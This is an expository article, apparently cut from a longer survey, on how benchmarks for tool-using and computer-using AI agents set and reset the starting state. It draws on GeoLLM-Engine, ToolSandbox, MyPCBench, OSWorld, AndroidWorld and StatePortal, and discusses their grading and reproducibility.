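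The researchers then ran that configuration on 100,000 queries instead of 10,000, and success barely changed, from 77.35% to 76.81%. They conclude that harder tasks are more useful than more tasks. That's good advice, but the experiment could hardly have come out otherwise, because the extra queries came from the same generator and could only make the estimate more precise. With 10,000 queries, the sampling margin of error is already less than one percentage point either way.

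GeoLLM-QA and GeoLLM-Engine tested the same version of GPT-4 Turbo with the same prompting methods. The jump from about a third on GeoLLM-QA to 81% on GeoLLM-Engine therefore comes from differences between the benchmarks rather than progress in the model or the prompting.

| | GeoLLM-QA | GeoLLM-Engine |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | 117 | 174 |
| Source of the ground truth | GPT-4 solutions, with people overseeing | Agreement among ten GPT-4 Turbo solutions |
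| Requirements for success | The final platform state matches | The reply, output, map view and interface view match |
| False-premise prompts | One in ten | None reported |
| GPT-4 Turbo, chain-of-thought, no examples: correctness | 94.59% | 80.88% |
| The same configuration: success | 34.99% | 77.35% |

GeoLLM-Engine's test for success should be harder to pass because it also covers the reply and the detected objects, but the agents did far better on it. The vote had already removed many hard tasks, and whatever caused GeoLLM-QA tasks to fail without any bad calls may be absent from GeoLLM-Engine. Nobody has separated these effects, so the difference between the two success rates is meaningless.

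The last two rows also show that the correctness ratio is a poor guide to task success. On GeoLLM-Engine, GPT-4 Turbo made a larger share of errors but completed more than twice as many tasks. GPT-3.5 Turbo, prompted the same way, completed 64.66% of GeoLLM-Engine's tasks with a correctness ratio of 40.20%. Many of its errors must have been harmless, like the pointless document lookup in the harbour example.

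### Where "here" went

The tuple {q, T, r, S} records the state of the map after the agent finishes, but not before it starts. If a benchmark contained "Detect all objects here" twice, once for the harbour and once for the airfield, the two tasks would have the same q but different final states, and the tuple would not include the reason for the difference. GeoLLM-Engine's grader does start both sets of calls from the same S₀, but the task writer doesn't set or vary S₀ as part of the task.

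The sample prompts suggest that the tasks rarely depended on the state of the map. GeoLLM-QA's examples name Ancona, Barbados and the airport in Mexico City. Of the seven that Singh and colleagues print for GeoLLM-Engine, three name a place and one names a dataset, a type of land use and a range of dates. The other three are requests for a Google search, a fact from a named paper, and the detector that the platform's documentation recommends for ships. For all of these prompts, the agent should do the same thing wherever the analyst has panned the map beforehand.

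The sample tasks may not represent the full benchmarks. Some tasks may well depend on the starting view, since GeoLLM-Engine's categories include tasks such as opening the images that belong to detections already on the map. Neither paper reports how many such tasks there are or scores them separately, so the success rates can't show how well an agent works out what "here" means.

The way GPT-4 wrote the tasks probably made their wording more explicit. For GeoLLM-Engine, it worked from a list of categories, coordinates and dates, and the easiest way to use such a list is to put its entries in the prompt. The vote may have had the same effect, since ten solutions to an ambiguous prompt are likely to differ. A prompt with an ambiguous "here" would tend to fail the vote, even if a person looking at the map would have known what it meant.

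*LLM-dCache* (Singh, Fore and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up about speed by the same group, came closer to the analyst's situation. It describes an analyst who asks for satellite images around Newport Beach in California and then says "Now, detect airplanes in this area". The group gave the agent a cache, a small store of recently loaded data that it can read five to ten times faster than the main database. For their version of GeoLLM-Engine, they chose prompts so that each had an 80% chance of needing data already in the cache. With the cache, GPT-4 Turbo completed 70 to 76% of the tasks, about the same as without it. On average across models and prompting methods, the agents finished 1.24 times faster with the cache.

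In this test, the agent's best choice of tool depends on the state. If the cache holds the 2022 xView1 images, the agent should read them from there, and otherwise it should load them from the database. But the correct map is the same either way, so a request to plot those images is not state-dependent in the sense used here. The harness also writes the contents of the cache into the prompt, so the agent doesn't have to check the cache itself.

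### The same model wrote the test and took it

GPT-4 wrote the questions and reference solutions for both benchmarks, and GPT-4 Turbo then got the best scores. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that this could bias GeoLLM-Engine, and say they were working on a mix of model-written and program-written tasks. A model may find its own phrasing easy to follow, and the ground truth may reflect its habits, such as where it draws Madrid's boundary. The only other model they tested was GPT-3.5 Turbo, also from OpenAI, so their results can't show whether other companies' models were at a disadvantage.

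*Geo-OLM* (Stamoulis and Marculescu, 2025) later ran GeoLLM-Engine tasks with models from several companies. Using the original style of agent, Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-72B completed 85.12% of the tasks and OpenAI's GPT-4o completed 81.97%, so any advantage that GPT-4's authorship gave OpenAI's models was too small to put GPT-4o ahead on success. Qwen scored lower on correctness, with 45.75% to GPT-4o's 59.06%. That gap could reflect bias, because correctness rewards an agent for making the same calls as the reference solution, or Qwen may just have made more unnecessary calls.

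The original GeoLLM-QA and GeoLLM-Engine papers both include plans to release the code and the benchmark, but as of December 2026 neither appears to have a public repository. The official publication page for Singh and colleagues' GeoLLM-Engine paper has only the PDF and a citation. The satellite datasets are public, but without the prompts, reference states and grader, nobody outside the group can count the state-dependent tasks or determine why so many GeoLLM-QA tasks failed. Even Stamoulis, who co-wrote both benchmarks, reimplemented the tools for experiments with Marculescu.

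### GeoLLM-Squad and after

*Multi-Agent Geospatial Copilots for Remote Sensing Workflows* (Lee, Paramanayakam and colleagues, 2025) extends GeoLLM-Engine, which it describes as open-source, into GeoLLM-Squad. The new system has 521 functions and covers farming, climate, cities and forests as well as object detection. One model, the orchestrator, splits a request into parts and passes them to specialised agents, so that one loads the data, another filters it and a third draws the map.

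GPT-4o wrote the tasks, starting with 56 sample prompts based on the researchers' seed tasks. People wrote out the steps for solving each one and checked GPT-4o's own solutions. With those as examples, GPT-4o generated 2,000 new tasks with solutions. GeoLLM-Squad, running on the smaller model GPT-4o-mini, reached a correctness of 60.29%. The best single agent built on GeoLLM-Engine reached 43.32%, using less than a third as many tokens. Lee and colleagues had to test the single agent on one field at a time because it failed when they combined more than three fields, or roughly 300 tools.

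They report no success rate, so the 60.29% correctness is hard to interpret, because correctness and success were only loosely related in the earlier benchmarks. When Stamoulis and Marculescu reran GeoLLM-Squad on its own tasks with GPT-4o-mini, correctness was similar, at 59.46%, and the success rate was 87.7%. The sample prompts again name the place, such as a request to plot the airplanes in Sydney from xView1.

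These scores are out of date. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-3.5 Turbo are several generations old, and by early 2025 GPT-4o could solve nearly all of GeoLLM-Engine's tasks. Stamoulis and Marculescu raised its success rate from 81.97% to 95.63% by changing the harness. Mainly, they had the model keep track of its current stage (loading, filtering, detecting or mapping) and added checks for errors and for stopping too early. Map analysis in general is still hard for agents, and the best one solved only 32.7% of the tasks on *GISAgentBench* in August 2026.

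Stamoulis and Marculescu ran their version entirely from a command line, without the map interface, to avoid the work of connecting the tools to a user interface. Their results closely matched the earlier ones. When a prompt names the place and date, such as the Port of Istanbul and May 2020, an analyst doesn't need to zoom in on the map first.

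## How is a task written so that its correct result depends on the starting state?

The prompts Singh and colleagues published rarely depend on the state of the map. For a task to depend on it, the writer has to leave details such as the place and date out of the prompt, set them in the software, and work out the correct result from both the prompt and the software's state.

### The four parts of a task

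A complete task specification contains:

- the starting state s₀, meaning everything in the software that could affect the result
- the prompt q
- the permitted actions, such as which tools the agent can call, how many steps it gets, and whether it may change settings or ask the user a question
- the required end state R(q, s₀), which covers both what the agent should change and what it should leave alone

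Whether a task tests reference can depend on the permitted actions. For example, an agent with a Detect button that automatically uses the drawn region doesn't need to know where that region is.

The starting state can hold at least five kinds of context:

| Context | Example request | What a different starting state would change |
|---|---|---|
| What is in view or selected | "Detect all objects here" | The area to search |
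| Which data the user has loaded | "Count the vessels" | The images, and so the count |
| Settings that block an action | "Send Ana the count", with the connection switched off | The steps needed, but not the message |
| Earlier records | "Export it in the same format as last time" | The file type |
| Facts about the user | "Book my usual restaurant" | The restaurant |

Records and facts about the user overlap. The platform may store the last export as a single entry, but it probably has no entry for the user's usual restaurant, so the agent has to infer that from many bookings.

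### Two views and two datasets

Suppose the analyst types "Count the vessels here and export them". The task writer prepares two map views, of the harbour and of an anchorage further out, and two sets of imagery, from 3 May and 10 June. Nobody has drawn a region, so "here" means the visible area. The agent has to report the count and save a file with the position of each vessel. With invented numbers, the correct results are:

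| Map view | Loaded imagery | Correct count | Correct file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harbour | 3 May | 14 | 14 positions in the harbour |
| Harbour | 10 June | 9 | 9 positions in the harbour |
| Anchorage | 3 May | 6 | 6 positions in the anchorage |
| Anchorage | 10 June | 11 | 11 positions in the anchorage |

An agent that always reports 14 vessels and exports the same file is right in the first row and wrong in the other three. More generally, if the writer pairs one prompt with k starting states, and no single result is correct in more than m of them, an agent that always gives the same result scores at most m/k, which is 1/4 here. An agent that guesses at random without using the state also scores at most m/k on average, because each result it might give is correct in at most m of the k states.

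The pattern of failures can also show which part of the state an agent ignores. An agent that reads the map view but always loads the May imagery gets the two May rows right and the two June rows wrong. With only one starting state, that agent would appear to handle the task either perfectly or not at all, depending on which state the writer picked.

Asking for the file makes lucky correct answers less likely. If the harbour held 14 vessels on both dates, the count alone couldn't show which images the agent had used, but the vessels' positions probably could.

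### When is such a task fair?

A fair task of this kind has to meet three conditions.

The state must contain enough information to identify what the instruction refers to, and the permitted actions must give the agent access to that information. For example, if a task depends on a map view that exists only on the analyst's screen and no tool returns it, a failure doesn't measure the agent's ability.

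**The starting state should leave only one possible referent.** If the analyst has drawn a region that covers half the visible harbour, "here" could mean the region or the whole view. The writer can remove the region, accept both answers, or treat a clarifying question as the correct response, but shouldn't mark either reading wrong.

**The prompt does not leak the context.** With "Count the vessels here in the port", the agent can rule out the anchorage without looking at the state. A default can also leak the answer, for example if the platform always opens on the harbour. Researchers can check for leaks by giving the agent the prompt without access to the state, much like blind tests of questions about images. An agent that scores well above m/k without that access is getting the context from somewhere else.

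The conditions are hardest to meet for facts about the user. *iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) has 130 phone tasks written for an invented person, Jordan Avery, whose 26 apps hold consistent records of past activity. The agent gets a history of 3,051 events but not the separate profile of Jordan's habits and preferences. Each of the profile's 92 entries is linked to the events that support it, so the profile can be recovered from the history.

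Each missing detail of a task is either "inferable" from the history or "ask-only", meaning that only the user knows it. In "book me my usual restaurant for tomorrow", past reservations show which restaurant Jordan means, but only Jordan knows the time and the party size. The agent can get ask-only details by questioning a simulated user, a language model playing Jordan with the missing values in its instructions. These details meet the findability condition only because the agent is allowed to ask. Of the 130 tasks, 76 have at least one ask-only detail.

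Coding agents drafted 188 candidate tasks, and eight people reviewed them. For details the agent was meant to infer, the reviewers looked for an explicit fact or a dominant pattern in the history. Where the evidence was mixed, they edited the records until one answer stood out. For details the agent could learn only by asking, they checked that the history didn't reveal the answer and, where possible, chose a value different from the app's default. Two more people then carried out the tasks in the simulator.

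Claude Opus 5 did best of the seven models tested. It met 91.6% of the criteria for carrying out the requested operations, such as making a reservation, but completed only 47.7% of tasks in full. It got 76.3% of the details it could infer right, and 51.3% of those it could learn only by asking.

The ask-only results suggest that guessing still worked fairly often. Kimi K3 asked about only 15.9% of the ask-only details but got 39.3% of them right. Ning and colleagues average the two figures differently, so they aren't strictly comparable, but the gap is still large. Some values were presumably easy to guess despite the reviewers' precautions. In other cases accepting the default was a mistake, as when an agent booked a round trip on the dates the app had filled in.

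They also varied how much history the agent saw. Qwen3.8-27B got 35% of the inferable details right with no history and 63% with the 50 most relevant events. Giving it the full history didn't improve on that. Even with no history, the agent could open the apps and look, so the 35% isn't a pure guessing rate. More history didn't help with the details the agent could only get by asking. Telling Claude Sonnet 5 to identify gaps and ask about them before starting raised its success rate from 39.2% to 53.8%, but the share of its questions that were necessary fell from 60.4% to 42.5%.

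### When a setting is in the way

*TOOLSANDBOX* (Lu, Holleis and colleagues, 2024) is a test from Apple built around settings that block tools. The agent has up to 34 tools for contacts, messages, reminders, maps and the like. Each of the 1,032 scenarios specifies an initial "world state" (the paper's term for the system state), the opening messages, the available tools, and the events that must or must not happen.

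Suppose the user asks the agent to text someone while mobile service is off. The messaging tool returns an error. The agent has to turn on mobile service, but that fails too if the phone is in low-battery mode. The agent then has to turn off low-battery mode, turn on mobile service and send the message again. The user mentions neither setting and may not know about them.

The correct result of this task does not depend on the starting state, because the same text message should reach the same person whatever the settings were. The state only changes the steps needed to send it. Other ToolSandbox requests, such as postponing the user's next reminder, have results that do depend on the state.

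One annotator wrote the scenarios by starting from simple, fully specified requests and then writing variations of them. In one example, the user wants a reminder to buy chocolate milk at a particular shop tomorrow at 5 p.m. In one version, everything works. In another, wifi is off and the agent has to turn it on before it can look up the shop. In a third, the agent has no tool that gives the current time, so it can't work out when "tomorrow" is and should say so instead of inventing a date. A second annotator then played the agent, seeing only the messages an agent would see, to check that each task was feasible.

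GPT-4o plays the user because some requests, such as "Create a reminder", leave out details that the agent has to ask for. When GPT-4o knew only the user's goal, it made things up in 12.4% of conversations. For example, when asked which reminder it meant, it invented a doctor's appointment. Lu and colleagues reduced the rate to 6.97% by adding sample dialogues and a list of what the user does and doesn't know. The list sometimes includes part of the expected result, with an instruction not to reveal it, so the simulated user could also tell the agent what a request refers to.

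The simulated user's total error rate was about 8% with each of the three agents checked, which makes comparisons between those agents reasonable. But in *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a related test with images, the simulated user failed in 30 of 258 scenarios with Claude 4.5 Opus and in 72 with GLM 4.6V.

### Milestones and minefields

An agent can turn on mobile service before or after it looks up a phone number, so comparing its calls with one fixed sequence would be unfair. ToolSandbox instead lists milestones, which are events that must happen, some of them in a set order. For the text message they are:

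1. The settings show that mobile service is on.
2. The agent searches the contacts with the right arguments. This can come before or after the first milestone.
3. The agent calls the messaging tool with the right arguments, after both of the above.
4. The message database contains a text to the right number with roughly the right content.

The grader compares each milestone with the state and messages at each turn and gives a similarity between 0 and 1. It then finds the matching of milestones to turns that respects the required order and has the highest average similarity. With m milestones,

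score = (1/m) × (sum of the m similarities), or 0 if the agent hits a minefield

A minefield is an event that must not happen, such as the agent calculating the days until a date without any way of knowing today's date. An agent that turns on mobile service and finds the contact but never sends the text scores (1 + 1 + 0 + 0)/4 = 0.5. Because agents can earn partial credit like this, the scores below, which are multiplied by 100, are not percentages of tasks completed.

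| Model (2024) | All scenarios | Several tool calls | Blocking settings | Converting values, such as "this Friday" to a date | Missing tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 73.0 | 80.1 | 84.0 | 76.6 | 42.0 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 69.2 | 70.0 | 74.5 | 71.1 | 57.3 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 65.6 | 73.9 | 82.6 | 70.4 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4 | 64.3 | 69.0 | 69.2 | 65.2 | 33.6 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 63.8 | 66.2 | 84.5 | 65.5 | 44.2 |
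| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 60.4 | 49.8 | 70.5 | 51.6 | 76.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 29.8 | 9.5 | 19.5 | 6.1 | 76.8 |

Every model in Lu and colleagues' table scored higher on scenarios with blocking settings than on scenarios with several tool calls in general, so the scores don't really support their description of blocking settings as challenging even for the best models. Turning on a setting may be an easy milestone that raises the average. The tools also return informative errors, so the agent finds out that something is wrong and usually what it is. An agent that counts vessels in the wrong place on the analyst's map gets a normal-looking number instead of an error.

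GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus did worse than the smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Sonnet on tasks where a setting blocked the requested action. The larger models often issued several calls at once, such as turning on mobile service and sending the text. ToolSandbox deliberately makes such calls fail whenever their order matters, though on a real phone they might sometimes work.

Mistral 7B has the highest score in the last column mainly because it rarely managed to call tools, so it seldom hit a minefield. The apparent caution of o3-mini in GeoBenchX may have had a similar explanation.

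*Rethinking the Role of Tool Graph Memory in Multi-Turn Tool Use* (Hwang, Xuan and Kim, 2026) reports ToolSandbox scores of 72.4 for GPT-4.1, 70.1 for GPT-5.1 and 72.6 for the open-weight gpt-oss-120b, on the same scale as the 2024 table. The paper used 207 of the scenarios, so the two sets of scores can't be compared directly, but the newer ones are clearly not close to 100. Adding one instruction not to give up before trying the available tools raised the scores of three smaller models by between 3 and 7 points. That makes sense because agents in this test often discover the state when a tool call fails.

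*SO-Arena* (2026) changes the scoring to give full marks whenever the agent reaches the complete goal state without hitting a minefield. This is closer to the required end state R(q, s₀), since it doesn't penalise an agent for taking a route the annotators didn't foresee.

The number of permitted tools seems to matter less than it did in 2024, when Claude 3 Sonnet's score fell from 67.2 with only the necessary tools to 58.8 with all tools. *ToolBottleneckBench* (2026) repeated the comparison on 32 scenarios with 12 configurations and found that extra tools raised token use more clearly than they lowered success.

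### One person's whole computer

When a setting blocks a task, the context is a single switch. *MYPCBENCH* (Jang, Jang and colleagues, 2026) instead fills a Linux desktop with the records of one person, Michael Scott, the regional manager of a paper company in the American television series *The Office*. He is logged in to 17 imitation web apps, including a bank, a calendar, a messenger and an airline. The apps hold about 42,000 rows of data, including 1,812 bank transactions and 2,398 emails.

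Records on this scale can easily contradict each other. If the calendar shows a dinner on Saturday and the restaurant app shows it on Friday, "my dinner with Holly" has no single correct date. Jang and colleagues avoid this by generating all the records from one file that describes the persona. One entry for a dinner at Cooper's Seafood House produces a restaurant reservation, a bank charge, a calendar event, a worried message to a colleague about what to wear, and browser searches about being charming at dinner. The apps also stay consistent during a run, so a new food order adds a bank charge and a confirmation email. The file does include some deliberate contradictions to test whether agents check every relevant source.

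The 184 tasks are based on requests that users of OpenClaw, a personal assistant agent, posted in its online community. The researchers went through 2,749 requests, dropped duplicates and impossible ones, and changed the names and dates to match Michael's records. One task asks what he usually tips on food delivery, which the agent has to work out from past orders. Another asks whether his credit card balance leaves room for two trips he has already booked. At least two researchers reviewed every task on the running system to check that the people and places it mentions exist there and that the agent can get the answer from the computer alone.

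A language model grades each run against a list of 3 to 13 criteria. The main score counts only tasks in which the agent met every criterion, while the partial score gives credit for each criterion met. Epoch AI uses the same two kinds of score for OSWorld 2.0, a set of 108 much longer computer tasks.

| Model | Tasks completed in full | Partial score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 55.4% | 81.8% |
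| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 39.1% | 65.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 29.3% | 54.1% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 19.0% | 48.8% |
| Qwen 3.5 35B-A3B | 7.6% | 42.5% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 2.7% | 7.0% |

Opus completed 66% of single-app tasks. On tasks involving seven or more apps, Opus completed 36% and GPT-5.5 completed 4.5%.

Jang and colleagues sorted the criteria that the six models failed into five types. The agent stopped too early in 354 cases, skipped a necessary app in 323, gave up after an error or a pop-up in 129, and left a document unfinished or unsaved in 47. It made up a fact about Michael in only 31. Most failures therefore came from leaving part of the computer unread or part of the job undone. The counts are approximate because they come from the grading model's explanations.

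Some failures concerned which actions were permitted. All the agents could use both the graphical interface and a command line, but the two Claude models sometimes read an app's data with a command when the criteria required them to open the app itself. One run failed for this reason even though the agent had investigated the project board at length. That criterion is too strict if the user only wants the answer. If the user wants a visible change on the screen, the prompt should include that requirement.

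By July 2026, scores on the official leaderboard had risen. Yutori's *MyPCBench Leaderboard* (2026), a copy of the official one, ranks Claude Opus 4.8 first with 62.0%, at a limit of 200 steps instead of 100. It also lists higher scores for most of the original models, including 50.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 45.1% for GPT-5.5. Sonnet's average number of steps is unchanged, so the researchers probably regraded the old runs. If so, about 11 points of its score depend only on how the runs were graded. The list predates the strongest current models.

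MyPCBench's tasks depend heavily on the starting state, but that state never varies, because every task starts from the same copy of Michael's computer. An agent could get a high score partly by guessing what a regional manager's records are likely to contain, and models also know a lot about this character. Rerunning the tip question with different past orders would show whether the agent had read them. The generator makes this fairly easy because the records come from one file, but someone would also have to rewrite the grading criteria.

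### Changing the state without changing the request

*KnowU-Bench* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) varies the user's records. Some of its phone tasks have no prompt, and the agent receives only the time, the place, the screen and a log of the user's past behaviour. It has to decide whether to act, ask or do nothing. Each of these situations occurs with four different users, including a student and a grandmother, so ordering a coffee on arrival at the office could be right for one user and wrong for another. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, 80% of the failures on these tasks were wrong decisions about whether to step in.

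If the agent has only three options, the same option must be correct for at least two of the four users. An agent that chose it every time without opening the logs could then be right for half of them, so m/k is at least 2/4. m/k can be lower when the correct action differs for each user, such as when each action involves a different order. WorldGUI, a desktop benchmark, also starts the same task from several states.

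The wording of the request has to stay constant when the map view changes, because otherwise the task writer can't tell which change made the agent fail. *PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of wording by keeping 74 computer tasks the same and having a language model rephrase each request in the voice of four different people, such as an expert or a retired person. Average task completion across nine models fell from 0.689 to 0.441. Part of that drop comes from the grading, because some of the rephrased requests added conditions, such as confirming a price before the agent sent anything. An agent that stopped to confirm did what the person wanted but failed the original check.

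## How is every agent given the same starting state?

Suppose two agents attempt the harbour task one after the other on the same copy of the map software. The first stops with a region drawn around the airfield. If nobody resets the software, a good second agent detects the aircraft there and fails, because the grader still expects ships. If the first agent instead left correct ship detections on the map, the second can pass without doing anything. In both cases, we can't tell from the difference between their scores which agent is better.

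Benchmarks avoid this by saving a starting state and restoring it before each run. They differ in how much of the system they save.

### Websites in containers

*WebArena* (2023) runs its own copies of several kinds of website, including a shop with about 90,000 products, a forum with 127,390 posts and a map of the north-eastern United States. Each site runs in a Docker container, an isolated package that holds a program and everything it depends on. The container's stored image includes the site's code and whole database, so every research group that downloads it gets the same products and posts.

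The database also includes a purchase history for the user, who has placed more than 35 orders on the shopping site over two years. A saved cookie logs the agent in automatically, so a request about "my last order" would have a definite answer.

Researchers reset a site by deleting the running container and starting a new one from the image, which takes between a few seconds and a minute. Tasks that only involve looking something up don't need a reset unless the agent changes something by accident. *The BrowserGym Ecosystem for Web Agent Research* (2024) describes a toolkit that automates the reset, so one agent's edit to a user's profile doesn't carry over to the next agent. The main drawback is the disk space required. WebArena's copy of Wikipedia alone takes 89 GB, according to *TimeWarp* (2026).

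### A saved machine and a setup script

Restoring a website doesn't restore the user's open files, windows or cursor position. *OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) therefore runs each of its 369 tasks on a virtual machine, a whole computer simulated in software. A snapshot records the machine's complete state at one moment, and the harness can restore that state at any time.

For each task, the harness restores a general snapshot, and a setup script then makes the changes that the task needs, such as copying files onto the machine, opening them or resizing a window. Xie and colleagues decided against saving a separate snapshot for each task because each would take up gigabytes, much of it hardware state irrelevant to the task. The tasks have 302 distinct starting states, and each setup took about an hour of human work. Many tasks begin in the middle of some work, because that is often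 when people ask for help.

The documentation for OSWorld gives a task in which the user asks the agent to turn "the webpage I'm looking at" into a PDF, save it to the desktop under the default filename and set the margins to none. The run goes as follows:

1. The harness restores the virtual machine, which removes anything an earlier agent left behind.
2. The setup script starts the Chrome browser and opens a blog post about language-model agents. This post is now the referent of "the webpage I'm looking at".
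3. The agent receives the prompt and an observation, such as a screenshot. It has to open the print dialogue, choose the PDF option, change the margins and save the file.
4. The grader fetches the PDF from the desktop, makes its own PDF from the post's web address and compares the two.
5. The harness restores the machine for the next task, and the agent's PDF disappears.

A task writer could easily vary this state-dependent task by opening a different page in step 2, but would also have to give the grader the new address and filename.

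The blog post is on the live internet, outside the snapshot. If its author edits the text, the grader's reference changes too, so a correct run should still pass. But a new title could make a correct run fail, because Chrome takes the default filename from the title and the grader looks for one fixed filename.

### App data on an emulated phone

*AndroidWorld* (Rawles, Clinckemaillie and colleagues, 2024) runs 116 tasks in 20 apps on an emulator, which is software that imitates a phone. It fixes the phone model, the Android version and the app versions, and resets the clock to 15:34 UTC on 15 October 2023 at the start of every task. The apps need no login and store their data on the phone, so no account on a remote server can change between runs.

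Before each task, setup code writes the necessary records into the apps, and afterwards teardown code cleans up. A random seed, a number that determines all the random choices, sets details such as names, dates and file contents. Two agents given the same seed get the same task. A different seed usually changes the prompt as well, because the prompt includes details such as the date and title of a calendar event. Comparing seeds therefore doesn't isolate the effect of the state the way comparing the two map views did.

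| | WebArena | OSWorld | AndroidWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saved state | Each site's code and database | A whole machine, plus a setup script for each task | Fixed phone and app versions, plus a seed for the task data |
| Reset between runs | Replace the container | Restore the machine and run the next script | Reset the clock, clean up and write new app data |
| Main costs | Large disk images and up to a minute per reset | Large machine images and about an hour of work per setup | 2 GB of memory, 8 GB of disk, and graders that work for every seed |

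Newer benchmarks combine these methods. *OS-Omni* (2026) has 300 tasks on computers, phones and the web. It restores virtual machines for Windows and Linux, clones them for macOS, and resets and seeds an Android emulator. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) hosts its own copies of the websites that hold task information.

### What can still differ after a reset

Restoring a snapshot sets the machine's state at one moment, but what happens next can depend on the date, the network and the speed of the computer. XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) describes many such problems, which the benchmark's maintainers found while working through about 300 pieces of feedback.

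Some tasks, such as those involving reservations, expired as time passed, so the team extended some booking periods from four months to more than eight. AndroidWorld can avoid this by resetting the phone's clock, but that wouldn't help with a live booking site, which has its own clock.

Websites changed their layouts, blocked visitors from some regions or required the agent to prove it was human. Epoch AI's review of *OSWorld* found that 10% of the tasks relied on live web data. Eight tasks that use Google Drive may not start properly if the network address changes, so the maintainers let researchers leave them out and report results on the other 361.

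Background loading caused a subtler problem in a task that asks the agent to copy an image to "where my cursor is located" in a document. The setup script opens the document and presses the down key eight times to put the cursor on the ninth line. If the word processor is still loading, those key presses can miss the document and leave the cursor somewhere else. The same prompt then refers to a different place, so an agent that correctly inserts the image at the cursor would presumably fail.

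On some cloud machines, the office software took a minute to open the first time because the disk image was still loading in the background. The team made the script wait until each file had opened, and cut the image from 50 GB to 25 GB.

Simulated machines can also lack hardware that a task needs. An agent asked to switch off Bluetooth may find that the machine has none, and it's unclear whether that counts as success or as an impossible task. *Do Multi-Agents Dream of Electric Screens?* (2026) had to split AndroidWorld's tasks among three kinds of device. Tasks that needed a settable clock or real Bluetooth ran on physical phones, those that needed text messages or a camera ran on the standard emulator, and the rest ran on cloud emulators.

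An agent may act differently from one run to the next, even on identical machines, because language models usually choose their words partly at random. Xie and colleagues ran their models at a temperature of 1.0, which keeps this randomness. The remedy is to repeat the runs, which leaderboards often don't do. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* lists August 2026 scores of 86.0% for Claude Fable 5 and 83.4% for Claude Opus 5, each from a single run.

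If every task were equally hard, randomness alone would give each of those scores a standard deviation of about two percentage points. The true figure is probably smaller, because an agent is almost certain to pass some tasks and fail others. Still, one run each is weak evidence for a gap of 2.6 points.

### Do the same actions always lead to the same end state?

Singh and colleagues assumed that they do for GeoLLM-Engine, and Xie and colleagues' formal definition of a task makes the same assumption. It treats the next state as a function of the current state and the action:

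sₜ₊₁ = T(sₜ, aₜ)

On a real machine, the next state also depends on outside influences such as the time and the network, which we can call eₜ:

sₜ₊₁ = T(sₜ, aₜ, eₜ)

A reset restores s₀ but not the sequence of outside influences, so the assumption holds only when those influences don't matter to the task.

In *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, D'Oro, Silwal and colleagues (2026) recorded the clicks and keystrokes from a model's successful runs and replayed them with a small script that takes no input from the screen.

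| Benchmark | Model that made the recordings | Model's success rate | Script's success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | Claude Opus 4.6 | 70.6% | 71.1% |
| MobileWorld (96 of its 201 tasks) | Gemini 3 Pro | 32.7% | 41.5% |
| DigiWorld | Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.7% | 6.9% |

The script can outperform the model because it needs only one successful recording per task. If a model succeeds with probability p on each attempt, it succeeds at least once in k attempts with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. A model that solves a task half the time has a 97% chance of solving it at least once in five attempts. If the software is deterministic, the script can then pass every time.

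On OSWorld, repeating the same actions led to a passing state on at least 71.1% of the tasks. The share of repeatable tasks may be higher, since the script has nothing to replay on tasks the model never solved. The grader checks only parts of the state, so other parts may have differed even when a task passed.

The experiment also shows that an agent can pass a task with only one starting state by repeating a memorised sequence of actions. D'Oro and colleagues built DigiWorld to prevent this. It has 15 imitation phone apps and varies the stored data, the visual theme and the opening screen. A request to find the most recent transaction, for example, has a different answer for each set of bank records. A program checks that each combination is possible and consistent, and that the task is not already solved at the start.

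However, the script's drop to 6.9% doesn't show how much the correct results varied, because a script that clicks on fixed coordinates fails if a button moves.

### Starting deep inside a program

A setup script can easily open a web page, but some states, such as a late stage of a game, take a long series of actions to reach. An agent clicking through to such a state has many chances to go wrong. Many games also draw their own graphics and provide no list of buttons for a script to use. *StatePortal* (Peng, Tao and colleagues, 2026) instead has an agent read the program's source code and write a checkpoint, a file that restores the state directly.

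1. Once for each application, an agent reads the source code and writes a "hook", an interface for loading states into the running program. This worked for all ten applications without human help, and a full repeat cost about $7.
2. For each test, an agent receives a description of the situation in ordinary language and searches the source code, for up to 16 turns, to find out how the program represents that situation.
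3. The agent writes the checkpoint, which contains the state to restore and the actions to carry out from there.
4. The harness loads the checkpoint and checks that the state matches what the checkpoint declares and that the program is still running properly. If the program can save this kind of state, it must also survive saving and reloading.
5. Hidden checks compare the program's internal values and a screenshot with what the test requires. Both have to pass, because a program can hold the right values and still display them wrongly.

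Peng and colleagues tested this on DeepStateBench, a set of 61 tasks in seven games and three other programs, including LibreOffice and the 3D-graphics program Blender. Each row of the table combines 549 trials from three models. Agent S3 is an existing agent that works through screenshots and clicks.

| Method | Reached the required starting state | Completed the task |
|---|---|---|
| Agent S3 from the opening screen | 7.8% | 0% |
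| Agent S3 from a generated checkpoint | 36.6% | 10.4% |
| StatePortal, which also acts through the hook | 38.4% | 27.5% |

The agent and its permitted actions are the same in the first two rows, so the difference between them shows the benefit of the checkpoints. StatePortal bypasses the interface, so the third row doesn't measure skill at using it. A stronger model, GPT-6 Astra, followed the same pattern, completing 0%, 14.2% and 30.6% of tasks.

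More than 60% of the attempts to build a checkpoint failed to produce the required state, so a benchmark writer would have to check each one before using it. A checkpoint only has to be built successfully once, though, because anyone can then reload it without calling a model. Peng and colleagues replayed 112 checkpoints and their actions 1,361 times in total, and 98.90% of the replays got the same verdict as the original run.

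That is a more direct test of determinism than the OSWorld replays, and the result is encouraging. The exceptions, about 15, came from two checkpoints, and all 328 replays of the 29 checkpoints that had originally passed also passed. But most of the 112 had presumably failed the first time, and a failure is easier to repeat than a success. The programs also ran locally, so the result is weak evidence about tasks on live websites. And because the method requires source code, outside researchers can't use it on most commercial software.

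### Control and realism

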